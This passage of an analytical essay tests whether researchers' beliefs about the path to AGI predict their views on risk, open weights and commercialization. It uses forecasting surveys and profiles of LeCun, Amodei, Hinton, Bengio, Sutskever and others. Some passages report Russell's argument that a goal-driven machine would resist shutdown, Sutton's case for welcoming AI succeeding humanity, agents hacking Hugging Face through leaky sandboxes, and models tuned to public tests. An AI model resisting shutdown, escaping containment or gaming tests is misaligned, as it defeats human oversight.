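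The proofs refute the claim that systems built on language models *cannot* do such work. They are evidence against the claim that such systems probably wouldn't do it by 2030, but they don't refute it, since events with a 10% chance do happen. Advocates of hybrids can cite the use of Lean as support, but the optimists had named Lean in advance as an addition to language models, so they have the better claim to have predicted this combination.

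Suppose a reader thought it equally likely that improved language models could do this kind of mathematics and that doing it would take a new architecture. The first view might imply a 50% chance of success by 2030 and the second a 10% chance, figures taken from the upper and lower quarters of LEAP's experts. Because success is five times as likely on the first view, after a success the reader should give that view a probability of 5/6, or 83%.

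The proofs are weaker evidence about AGI because many people who doubt that language models will lead to it could still have expected the models to be good at mathematics. In an invented example, the proofs have a 50% chance of appearing if language models lead to AGI, and a 30% chance if the models only become superb at work that a computer can check. A reader who began 50% confident that language models lead to AGI should then move only to about 63%.

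The effect on views about risk should be smaller still. One of the 37 questions in the 2023 study was whether, by 2030, AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems or one of the unsolved problems on David Hilbert's 1900 list. The Riemann hypothesis is on both lists. The median skeptic gave this a 20% chance and the median concerned participant 10%, so the group less worried about AI expected more from it in mathematics.

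Neither group expected success to change its view of the danger much. The skeptics' median risk estimate was 0.12% if AI solved such a problem and 0.10% if it didn't. The concerned group's was 20% if AI succeeded and about 24% if it didn't. Participants spent ten minutes on these forecasts, and people may react differently to a real event than to an imaginary one. When the concerned participants spent an hour instead of ten minutes on a question about deadly AI accidents, their median estimate of the risk if such accidents happened fell from 37% to 17%.

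Still, the answers on mathematics are reasonable, because a proof is evidence of what an AI can do, while the two groups disagreed mainly about what it would want, whether people could control it and how hard it would be to kill everyone. They could still disagree after a much larger display of ability. Ten participants said a year of economic growth above 15% before 2070 would make catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely and four said it would make no difference. Some saw such growth as a sign of dangerously capable AI, and others as evidence that people had learned to control it.

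Forecasters' accuracy about AI's abilities has not shown whose estimates of risk to trust, either. In the 2022 tournament, experts, who were more worried about AI than superforecasters, predicted that AI would first win a gold medal at the International Math Olympiad in 2030. Superforecasters predicted 2035. AI reached that standard in 2025, five years before the experts' date and ten before the superforecasters'. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall across 38 questions on AI and other risks that had answers by mid-2025.

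## What well-known researchers have said

Most readers know of this disagreement from the statements of a few famous researchers. Those statements can't show how common a view is, but unlike most survey answers, they usually come with reasons, so a reader can check whether a belief about the path to AGI is among them.

### Eight researchers in one table

The table uses only researchers' own words, from essays, talks, interviews and signed statements whose year is known. It doesn't count an employer's policy as a researcher's view. For example, Google signed a letter in July 2026 urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The letter doesn't show what Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, thinks about open weights. A blank cell means that the table doesn't score the researcher's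 position, though the researcher may still have one.

These eight well-known researchers are not a random sample. Journalists and conference organizers look for striking opinions, and this section includes some of the eight because they hold unusual combinations of views. Replacing Steven Byrnes with another researcher who doubts language models could change the result.

| Researcher | Path belief | Existential risk | Openness | Commercialization |
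|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | World models; larger language models won't be enough (2026) | AI takeover is science fiction (2026) | Every country should have access to open AI platforms (2026) | Wants to sell world models to industry (2026) |
| Dario Amodei | Scaling could bring powerful AI in a year or two (2026) | Serious, but careful choices can make it very small (2026) | No general ban on open weights; test dangerous abilities before release (2026) | Succeed commercially while competing on safety (2026) |
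| Demis Hassabis | Scale known methods as far as possible; one or two breakthroughs probably needed too (2025) | The risk isn't zero (2025) | Supports open science, but asks how to stop bad actors (2024) | Would have kept AI in the laboratory for longer (2025) |
| Stuart Russell | Investment in scaling was misplaced (2025) | Prohibit superintelligence until it is safe (2025) | | Remove systems that break safety rules from the market (2023) |
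| Gary Marcus | Neural networks need symbolic methods (2025) | More worried for now about unreliable AI than about AGI (2023) | | Review safety before wide release (2023) |
| Fei-Fei Li | World models; language models lack grounding in the physical world (2025) | Policy should rest on science, not science fiction (2025) | Opposed a bill that she thought would harm open-source AI (2024) | Promotes her startup's world-model product (2025) |
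| Richard Sutton | Learning from experience; language models are a dead end (2025) | AI will succeed humanity, and people can welcome it (2025) | | |
| Steven Byrnes | A brain-like learner will replace language models (2025) | Very high (2025) | | |

### LeCun and Amodei

LeCun and Amodei fit the hypothesis best, but their path beliefs explain less of their positions than one might expect.

LeCun is as skeptical of language models as ever. At the RAISE Summit in Paris in July 2026, he called them "completely useless, essentially" for signals such as video and industrial sensor readings, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026). But in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation with a Google executive, he said there was "no question" that machines would eventually match people in every domain, after a few conceptual breakthroughs.

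In Seoul in October, Yann LeCun gave several reasons for not fearing an AI takeover (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He said that today's AI isn't smart enough to control humanity, and that developers can fine-tune language models so that they don't give dangerous answers. He also said that AI will improve gradually across many fields, so no superhuman system will suddenly appear, and that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft.

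Only the first of these reasons depends much on his doubts about language models. If language models reached human level next year, he would have to give up that reason but could keep the others. His conversation with Manyika suggests that he would. Asked about a future in which AI systems are better than people at research, he answered that "we will still be their boss." He takes the same view of past accidents. He told Forlini that when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, they were doing what people had asked, and he blamed "leaky" sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain them. His belief about the path to AGI makes it seem further away to him, but most of his calm about AGI itself comes from confidence in engineering.

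Amodei's belief about the path to AGI matters more to his argument because it gives him a deadline. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he writes that the scaling laws have more than a decade of evidence behind them, and that powerful AI is likely if they hold for only another year or two. Because Congress can take several years to act, he wants binding rules now, modelled on those for aircraft. Outside experts would test the largest models for four dangers (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three), and the government could block a model that failed. His timetable depends on powerful AI being near, so someone who thought AGI was 30 years away would have little reason to accept it.

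But Amodei's view of how dangerous AGI will be doesn't depend on when he expects it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI carries a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see inside it and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He thinks the right choices can make the risk very small. He wants progress to slow down but considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) also criticizes "doomerism" and calls the belief that doom is inevitable false and self-fulfilling.

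LeCun and Amodei both think people can build advanced AI safely. LeCun expects ordinary engineering and safety standards to be enough, while Amodei thinks it will also take new laws and a slower pace. They also disagree about gradual progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for now wanting to slow down, one of which is the speed of AI's advance since about the summer of 2026.

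### Two arguments for openness

LeCun's main argument for open models is political. In a speech at the United Nations, transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026), he predicted that AI assistants will soon supply most of the information people receive. He said democracy and cultural diversity will be in danger if a few American and Chinese companies own all of those assistants. He compared restricting AI for security reasons to restricting the printing press in the 15th century.

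LeCun's remedy is Project Tapestry, which the AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition, launched in 2026 with him as its chief science advisor. Participants would train one shared model on their own computers and exchange only parameters, so none would have to hand over data. Each could then adapt the model to its own language, laws and values.

This argument depends on language models becoming important enough for control of them to be dangerous. It doesn't require that they fail to lead to AGI, so someone who expected scaling to produce AGI could accept the whole argument and find it more urgent.

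LeCun's belief about the path to AGI does support his case for open *research*. If AGI needed only more computing power, a rich company could build it in secret. LeCun told Manyika that it is an unsolved scientific problem on which "nobody has a monopoly on good ideas", so people who hide their work slow themselves down and may fool themselves about their results. This is a reason to publish ideas, but it has little bearing on whether to publish a finished model's weights. LeCun also accepts that companies will publish less as research gets closer to a product, and that governments could raise the threshold for publication on safety grounds, which would slow progress.

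Amodei is less opposed to open weights than his reputation suggests. Axios called Anthropic the most prominent holdout from the July letter, which Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI signed. Amodei responded that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". But he disputed the letter's claims about safety, writing on Anthropic's website that broad access may help attackers more than defenders, especially in biology. For example, a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. He wants developers to settle these questions by testing models before release.

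In his speech, LeCun said that people had "very widely overstated" the dangers of cyberattacks and recipes for biological weapons. He and Amodei therefore mainly disagree about how much a model can help a criminal. Amodei's belief in scaling affects his view, since he expects the next models to be much better at biology. But someone who doubts scaling would have the same reason for caution if they saw models do well on biology tests.

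### Both sell, and both have a stake

The cost of computing seems the most natural link between belief in scaling and selling products, but Amodei stresses a different one in his 2026 essays. He wants to show that a company can "build carefully and succeed commercially" so that its rivals copy its safety practices, which he calls a race to the top. When someone takes a job at Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then become more interested in the practice. Amodei thinks this strategy works best for the leading company, which gives him a reason to compete hard, though he admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

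Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can make AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Karpf points out that Anthropic is winning the race Amodei wants to slow, and is preparing to go public while citing a potential market of $30 trillion. A slowdown that froze the current ranking would benefit Anthropic. That is a good reason to want outsiders to set the rules, but it doesn't show that Amodei is wrong about the danger.

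LeCun also has a financial stake in his views. His company raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026), and it will be worth much less if language models turn out to handle the physical world well. He left Meta partly because he thinks the best uses of world models are in places such as power plants and drug factories, which Meta doesn't sell to. In *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*, Constantin (2026) reports his warning that AI laboratories face a "big bubble explosion" unless they raise their prices. He is criticizing how his competitors run their businesses, and his call for higher prices suggests that he doesn't dislike commercialization.

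Both men held their beliefs about the path to AGI for years before starting their companies, so neither seems to have adopted them to suit his business. Their views on risk and regulation are harder to separate from their interests, because each man's business would benefit if governments adopted his position.

### Doubters who want governments to act

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, is a clear exception to the hypothesis. He doubts scaling, yet he has signed several warnings about advanced AI. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he argues that people will probably give an advanced AI the wrong objective. A machine that competently pursues a fixed goal also has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. The argument applies whether the machine grew out of a language model or a world model.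 Russell's doubts about scaling therefore affect only his view of when the danger will come.

Russell also sees money as part of the problem. He told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that AGI would be worth at least 14 quadrillion dollars, and compared that value to a magnet pulling the industry forward. He asked for rules requiring companies to withdraw systems that break into other computers or copy themselves.

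Byrnes is an exception for a different reason. He expects brain-like systems to replace language models, and he fears them because he thinks they won't learn decency by imitating people. If he became convinced that language models would scale to AGI, he should worry less, but Russell would have no such reason to relax. A survey would record both men as fearing AGI and doubting that language models will scale to it, although Byrnes's fear depends largely on the path and Russell's hardly does.

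Marcus worries about AI because he has a low opinion of the technology. In a March 2023 essay, "AI risk ≠ AGI risk", he wrote that in the near term he feared "mediocre AI", meaning systems that are unreliable but widely deployed. Two months later he asked the Senate to require a safety review, like the one for new drugs, before a company releases a system to 100 million people. When companies sell chatbots that make things up, someone who expects the errors to continue has more reason to want regulation than someone who expects the next version to fix them.

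That argument is weaker than it was in 2023, because the systems have become far more capable. In any case, the hypothesis is about fearing extinction, which is different from wanting regulation.

### Sutton, Li and Hassabis

Sutton is hard to score. In September 2025 he told Dwarkesh Patel, who later interviewed Amodei, that language models mimic people instead of working out what to do, and that they lack real goals. He then gave an argument for why AI will eventually take over from humanity:

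1. No government or organization speaks for all of humanity, so nobody can decide for everyone how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

None of these four steps is about language models, so a believer in scaling could accept them all and expect the succession sooner. Sutton concluded that control will pass to AI or to people enhanced by it, and he encouraged listeners to see this as an achievement, since people can choose to regard such machines as their offspring. Many people who warn about AI would accept much of this forecast but call the outcome a catastrophe. They disagree with Sutton about what is valuable, and no discovery about scaling or world models would settle that disagreement. The first step is also weaker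 than it looks, because countries have sometimes agreed to restrain a technology without sharing a government.

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who leads the startup World Labs, shares LeCun's general view of the path. In a November 2025 essay, *From Words to Worlds*, she called language models "wordsmiths in the dark" because they know a lot about the world without having experienced it. But their technical plans differ considerably, and grouping them in a single "world model" camp would hide this. Li wants world models that can generate whole scenes, while LeCun said in Paris that "the very idea of a generative model does not work in the real world."

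Li opposed a 2024 California safety bill, arguing that it would harm universities and open-source developers, and in February 2025 she called for policy based on science rather than science fiction. This suggests she gives little weight to stories of AI takeover. But she also co-led a group that advised California in 2025 to prepare for risks that nobody has yet observed. The table tentatively lists her as unworried about existential risk.

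On scaling, Hassabis falls between the believers and the doubters. In December 2025 he said developers must push scaling as far as possible, because it will be at least a key component of AGI and could be the whole of it, but he suspected that one or two more breakthroughs would be necessary. He has called the risk of catastrophe "non-zero". In August 2025 he told the Guardian that he would have preferred to keep AI in the laboratory for longer and do more work like AlphaFold, his company's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Google was building models from the laboratory he runs into its products at the time, so his preference about commercialization was a poor guide to what his laboratory did.

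### Counting the fits

The hypothesis predicts that researchers who believe scaling will lead to AGI will worry about safety and favor closed, commercial development, while those who doubt it will be unworried and favor openness. The next table counts only positions scored in the first table and leaves out Hassabis, whose view of the path to AGI falls between the two groups.

| Stance | Fits | Misfits | Depends on the definition |
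|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | Amodei, LeCun, Li | Russell, Byrnes | Sutton, Marcus |
| Openness | Amodei, LeCun, Li | None | None |
| Commercialization | Amodei | None | None |

Whether Sutton and Marcus fit the link between belief in scaling and worry about existential risk depends on what counts as worry. Sutton fits if worry means being afraid, but not if it means expecting humanity to lose control. Marcus fits if only fear of extinction counts. If both men count as unworried, five of the seven researchers fit, and the correlation between belief in scaling and worry is about 0.47. If both count as worried, only three fit, and the correlation is about 0.26.

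Even the higher figure means little because Amodei is the only one of the seven who believes in scaling. Suppose worry is unrelated to beliefs about the path to AGI. If three of the seven are worried, there is a 43% chance (3/7) that he is one of them, and if five are, the chance is 71%. Counting Hassabis as a second believer would help the hypothesis a little. Four of the eight would then be worried if Sutton and Marcus are not, and the chance that both believers would be among the four by luck is 21% (4/8 × 3/7).

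On openness, all three people fit the hypothesis, but that is a small sample, and counting Amodei as a fit is generous because he opposes a general ban on open weights. Scoring each person's reasons would give the hypothesis less support, because neither LeCun's case for open models nor Amodei's case for caution rests mainly on how AGI will arrive.

The hypothesis predicts views on commercialization only for believers, so Amodei is the only test case. A stronger version, which also predicted that doubters resist commercialization, would fail for LeCun and Li, who both lead efforts to sell world models.

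### Capability and social effect

These positions all concern what AI will be able to do and how dangerous it will be. In their essay on the "missing quadrant", Kapoor and colleagues also ask what happens between AI gaining an ability and society changing because of it. They draw a chart with one axis for how seriously a person takes AI's potential to transform society and another for how seriously the person takes the bottlenecks that slow its effects, such as regulation, professional habits and the time organizations need to change.

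Kapoor and colleagues argue that many AI chief executives take AI's potential seriously but neglect the bottlenecks. They put some of the industry's strongest critics in the same group, because those critics also treat AI's capabilities as what matters and so try to slow their development. The opposite group treats existing institutions as fixed and wants the technology to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues say few people take both the potential and the bottlenecks seriously, and they count themselves among those few.

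This position fits the hypothesis poorly because it doesn't depend on any particular path to AGI. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they see a growing gap between its performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones, which is close to what Marcus and LeCun say about mathematics. In their own first tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced. But their policy rests on a forecast about how AI will spread, so it would hold for both language models and world models. Because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, they want society to become more resilient to attacks and accidents, and they treat making AI pursue the right goals as only one defence among several.

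In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that people should think of AI as a technology like electricity or the internet, not as a separate species. They counted even transformative technologies such as electricity as "normal."

The chart works less well for sorting individuals. Kapoor and colleagues say Amodei neglects the bottlenecks when he predicts that AI will compress a century of progress into a few years. They give the example of medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. Yet Amodei makes the same point in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He writes that a drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through the regulatory process, that AI will overload the system unless governments reform it, and that agencies should prepare to accept simulations in place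 of some experiments. He and Kapoor's group disagree about how quickly such obstacles will be overcome, which depends more on institutions than on AI.

The essay bears mainly on the second factor in the sum of risks set out earlier, the chance of catastrophe given AGI. Two people could agree on the path and the date but estimate that chance very differently because one expects banks, hospitals and governments to be well defended by then. None of the surveys discussed so far asked about both path beliefs and resilience.

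### What a signature reveals

Thousands of people have signed joint statements, which may make these better evidence than the views of a handful of individuals, but a signature records only agreement with a text and not the reasons for it.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published a letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The dangers it listed included propaganda, the loss of jobs and the loss of control of civilization. Russell and Marcus, who both doubt scaling, signed the letter. Hassabis did not, and neither did Amodei, the strongest believer in scaling among these researchers. This is the reverse of what the hypothesis would suggest. An obvious explanation is that a pause would have harmed the interests of Amodei and Hassabis, who run AI laboratories,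 but not those of the two professors.

Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, then students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, contacted the first hundred signers to ask about their motives and described the answers in *Why They're Worried* (2023). Relatively few of those who replied were worried about an approaching threat to humanity. Many were concerned mainly about how fast companies such as Google, OpenAI and Microsoft were competing. Many didn't expect a pause and signed to draw attention to the problem or to slow the race a little. Those who replied may not be typical of the first hundred, or of the tens of thousands who signed later. Still, the interviews show that newspapers were wrong to treat every signature as a prediction of doom.

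In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, avoided this mixture of concerns by publishing a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Amodei, Hassabis and Russell all signed, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Because the statement mentions extinction, signing it is much better evidence of a stance on existential risk than signing the pause letter. But it is no better evidence of what a signer believes about the path to AGI. Amodei expects scaling to be enough, Hassabis thinks it probably won't be enough on its own, and Russell considers much of the investment in it misplaced, and none of these views conflicts with the statement.

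The sentence also doesn't commit its signers to a remedy. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for one, a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. Russell signed again, and said that the proposal wasn't a ban in the usual sense but a demand for adequate safety measures. The heads of the leading laboratories did not sign. Other signers included Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, and the political strategist Steve Bannon. Many people on such a list have probably never formed an opinion about next-token prediction, so it would be a mistake to treat the whole list as a sample of researchers.

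A numerical example shows how little a signature says about the path. Suppose a quarter of researchers believe in scaling, and that 40% of believers and 30% of doubters would sign a warning about extinction. Among the signers, believers would make up

(0.25 × 0.40) / (0.25 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.30) = 0.31

Learning that a researcher has signed therefore raises the probability that they believe in scaling only from 25% to 31%. These figures are invented, but any statement that appeals almost equally to believers and doubters would give a similar result. A missing signature is usually even weaker evidence, because the person may dislike one phrase, distrust the organizers, fear an employer's reaction or never have seen the text.

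The most recent statement is the least informative about how researchers think AGI will be reached. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety organized a declaration that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". The organizers accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and criticized its decision earlier that year to drop a commitment to pause unilaterally under certain conditions. The Next Web reported that the signers ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible. By 24 November the organizers had counted more than 1,000 signatures.

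Three of the signers show how broad this coalition is. Max Tegmark co-founded the institute behind the pause letter. Steven Pinker, a psychologist, dismissed fears of an AI takeover in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. Judea Pearl, who won the Turing Award for his work on reasoning about probability and causes, said the same year that deep learning's achievements amounted to "just curve fitting". Pinker and Pearl may have changed their minds since, but they could have signed without doing so. A person can think that Anthropic's conduct doesn't match its warnings whether or not they believe the warnings, and without any view about how AGI will be built.

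## Researchers who changed their minds

LeCun and Amodei differ in age, nationality and training as well as in their beliefs about scaling, and any of these differences might explain why they disagree about AI's dangers. A researcher who changes their mind about the path to AGI still has the same upbringing, education and, mostly, temperament. Comparing that researcher's views before and after the change is therefore a better test of whether beliefs about the path affect views on safety, openness and commercialization.

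Suppose one researcher gives scaling a 30% chance of producing AGI by some date and puts the risk of catastrophe at 2%, while another gives 60% and 20%. Comparing the two suggests that belief in scaling makes people much more afraid. But if the first researcher later moves to 60% and their risk estimate rises only to 4%, most of the gap must have come from something else, such as how dangerous each of them expects AGI to be. As a formula:

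change in stance = *b* × change in path belief + effect of events

Here *b* is the change in stance for each unit of change in path belief. The subtraction removes the effects of anything that stays fixed in the person, but not the effects of events. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 could have changed a researcher's path belief and also frightened them for a separate reason, for example by showing how quickly companies would rush products out. LeCun changed neither his path belief nor his stance after the release, which supports the hypothesis a little.

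All four researchers below also left a job or founded an organization within about three years of changing their minds.

### Hinton and the advantage of digital copies

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for his work on neural networks, spent much of his career trying to make computers learn more like brains, which he assumed were better at learning. In early 2023 he decided that the opposite might be true. He told MIT Technology Review that the brain has about 100 trillion connections and the largest language models have at most about a trillion, yet GPT-4 had hundreds of times more knowledge than any one person. He thought GPT-4 might therefore have a better learning algorithm than the brain.

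His other reason was that digital systems can share what they learn. In CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he explains that identical copies of a model can each train on different data, then all adopt the average of the resulting changes to their connections. With a trillion connections, they exchange roughly a trillion bits. If a spoken sentence carries about 100 bits, a teacher would need ten billion sentences to pass on as much.

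His belief about the path changed, because he no longer thought AI had to become more like a brain to overtake people. This also shortened his timeline. He told the New York Times that he used to think such AI was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. Fortune (2023) quotes him as saying he "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people, and reports that he resigned from Google to speak about the danger. After news of his resignation, he told Reuters that AI was a bigger threat than climate change, and in late May he headed the list of signatories to the one-sentence statement on extinction, according to Fortune (2023).

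Hinton came to this belief first, then resigned, then warned the public. The delay between belief and warning is hard to interpret because he said he hadn't wanted to criticize Google or other companies publicly until he had quit. His silence before May 2023 therefore doesn't prove that he was unworried. He also gave his age, 75, as a reason for retiring, which helps explain why he left but not why he was worried.

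Hinton opposes publishing the weights of the largest models, and has compared it to letting people buy nuclear weapons at Radio Shack, an electronics chain. He argues that training such a model is very expensive, while adapting a published one for crime costs far less. This fits the hypothesis, but it may be a new opinion rather than a reversed one, since few people were debating the weights of dangerous models before 2023. His position on commercialization fits badly. If the hypothesis were right, believers in current methods would tend to sell them, but Hinton left a company and now criticizes the industry. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame*, reports Hinton's complaint that companies focus on short-term profits.

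Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings* that Hinton still expects AI to become much smarter than people, and soon. But in TMTPost's *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, he sees hope in building AI that cares about people as a mother cares about her child. Such an AI could rewrite its own code but wouldn't want to stop caring, just as most mothers wouldn't choose to switch off their maternal instincts. Nobody knows how to build this, and the idea faces Byrnes's problem of writing a reward function that makes kindness an end in itself. Still, Hinton has changed his view of how people might survive superintelligence, and that didn't require a new belief about how it will arrive.

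### Bengio, before and after LawZero

Yoshua Bengio had taken part in debates about AI's social effects for years, but he treated the loss of human control as a distant problem until ChatGPT changed his mind. In March 2023 he signed the letter calling for a pause, and in May he signed the statement on extinction. In July he told the same Senate subcommittee as Russell that human-level AI, once thought to be decades or even centuries away, might be only a few years or decades away.

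Bengio's view of the methods changed much less than his timeline. In *Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML*, an essay from March 2023, he and Edward Hu still argued that larger models alone wouldn't reason reliably, and that developers should separate a model of the world from the procedure that draws conclusions from it. He might well have said both before and after ChatGPT that scaling wasn't sufficient, even though his fear of catastrophe rose sharply. His case supports a link between fear and short timelines much better than a link between fear and belief in scaling.

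Bengio also names a cause that has little to do with evidence about AI. He told Goldman (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, that researchers engage in "motivated cognition", meaning that they avoid thoughts that threaten their self-image. He said he had done this himself until he thought about his children and whether they would have a future. If he is right, he could have accepted the case for worry years earlier. The shorter timeline may have influenced him less by supporting that case than by shocking him, which made the case harder to avoid.

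Of these cases, Bengio's next step comes closest to a change of stance that led to a change in belief about the path to AGI. On a World Economic Forum podcast, he said he had been really concerned about misalignment for three years and had therefore looked for its source. He traced it to AI systems having goals that nobody chose to give them. The search led him to "Scientist AI", the predictor without goals of its own described earlier, and changed his view of what people can build. In June 2025 he launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop Scientist AI. Its backers include the Gates Foundation and the Future of Life Institute.

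The new belief changed his stance again. Goldman reports that Bengio had felt "desperate" three years earlier because he had no idea how to fix the problem. But by January 2026 he was very confident that AI without hidden goals is possible, and his optimism had risen "by a big margin". He thought it could be built within a reasonable number of years, soon enough to have an effect before other companies' agents became too powerful. He conceded that few people working on catastrophic risk share his confidence. Critics of the plan point out that leading models are improving so quickly, and cost so much to match, that a safe alternative may arrive too late to matter.

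Bengio is still worried about the systems that companies are building. At the World Economic Forum's 2025 meeting in Davos, he said that companies were pouring resources into agents because that was where they could make "the fast buck". In a 2026 interview on CEOInterviews, he said Anthropic's Mythos had disproved the industry's view that AI would never be powerful enough to endanger society.

Bengio wants LawZero's work to be a global public good, but he doesn't think it should simply publish everything. He expects its board to make hard decisions about whom to work with and how to share results, so that nobody can turn the technology into "a tool of domination". He thinks this concern about who controls AI applies even to an AI that is technically safe.

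### Sutskever's return to research

In March 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, defended next-token prediction with the example of a detective novel in which the detective is about to reveal the criminal's name on the last page. He argued that to predict the next word well, a model has to have understood the plot, the characters and the clues. That July he and a colleague announced an OpenAI team for controlling superintelligence, which they thought could arrive within the decade and lead to human extinction.

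In November 2024, Sutskever told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token, had levelled off. A year later, in Patel's *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), he called 2020 to 2025 the "age of scaling" and said that AI had returned to an age of research. He thought a hundred times more scale would make a difference but wouldn't transform everything, because models generalize much worse than people do.

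Sutskever compared two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel agreed that the second would have the better career, and Sutskever said today's models resemble the first. He also suspected that developers design reinforcement learning tasks with public tests in mind, which would help explain why models do better on tests than in real work.

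According to The Decoder, he later clarified that scaling will keep bringing improvements, but that "something important" will still be missing. The detective argument can also still hold, because a perfect predictor might need to understand the plot even if real models, trained on a limited supply of text, don't predict perfectly.

There is little sign that Sutskever's doubts about scaling have made him less afraid of AI. When he co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in 2024, he said he meant safe in the sense of nuclear safety, according to GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?* In November 2025 he told Patel that "the whole problem is the power" and that it would help if somebody could cap the power of the strongest AI, though he wasn't sure how. He expected AI companies to become much more paranoid about safety once their systems began to feel powerful. He forecast that AI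 would learn as well as a person, and then become superhuman, in 5 to 20 years. That is later than "this decade", but soon enough for the danger to concern people working today.

His position on release did change. In 2024 he and his co-founders called safe superintelligence "our sole focus" (quoted in Fortune, 2024) and planned no products before achieving it. In the 2025 interview he said that over the previous year he had come to put more weight on releasing AI gradually and in advance. His main reason was that people, including most who work on AI, can't imagine very powerful systems and need to see them, which someone could accept whatever they thought about scaling.

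Two of his other reasons involve the path to AGI. He said SSI might drop its plan to go straight to superintelligence if timelines turned out to be long, presumably because a company can't rely on investors' money forever. On that reasoning, doubt about current methods pushes a laboratory towards selling products, the opposite of what a strong version of the hypothesis would predict. He also now imagines superintelligence as something like a brilliant 15-year-old who learns each job by doing it, rather than a finished mind that can already do every job. An AI like that has to be deployed to learn.

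Sutskever has a stake in this too. He benefits if investors believe that ideas matter more than computing power, because SSI had raised $3 billion, while Patel cited estimates that OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone. Sutskever replied that rivals spend much of their money on serving customers and developing product features, which narrows the gap in research. However, he never meant to do without large-scale computing. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) quoted him as saying that SSI had research "worthy of scaling up" when Nvidia agreed in July 2026 to increase the company's computing power roughly tenfold. The following month, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that some investors were thought to be pressing him for progress towards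 a product. A launch under such pressure would be weak evidence of his beliefs.

Sutskever held his view on openness before the age of scaling and has kept it since. In January 2016, in an email to Elon Musk that OpenAI later published, he wrote that it would make sense for the laboratory to become less open as it got closer to building AI. In March 2023 he told The Verge that open-sourcing AI was unwise because AGI would be so powerful. In 2025 he declined to explain his ideas about generalization to Patel because, he said, researchers can't discuss all such ideas freely. His argument depends on how powerful AI will be, so his doubts about scaling gave him no reason to change it.

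### Chollet and the reasoning models

François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to test whether AI can handle problems unlike those in its training data. In the summer of 2024 he argued that language models couldn't scale to AGI and said OpenAI had set progress back by 5 to 10 years.

That December, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on the original ARC-AGI test, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computing power. Chollet called this a "surprising and important" jump in a statement that Willison (2024) reproduces. He pointed out that OpenAI's models had taken four years to go from 0% to 5%, and said that everyone's intuitions about AI's capabilities would need updating. During 2025 he cut his own estimate of the time to AGI from about ten years to about five.

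Even so, Chollet didn't become a believer in scaling. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* describes his view that making models larger has reached its limit, and that the field is moving to systems that adapt to new problems and work out solutions as a programmer would. He could fit o3 into this view because it uses computing power to work through each puzzle instead of relying only on what it learned in training. He also warned in January 2025 that people were underestimating how simple the original puzzles were. That is a fair description of the test, but it would have been more persuasive before a machine did well on it.

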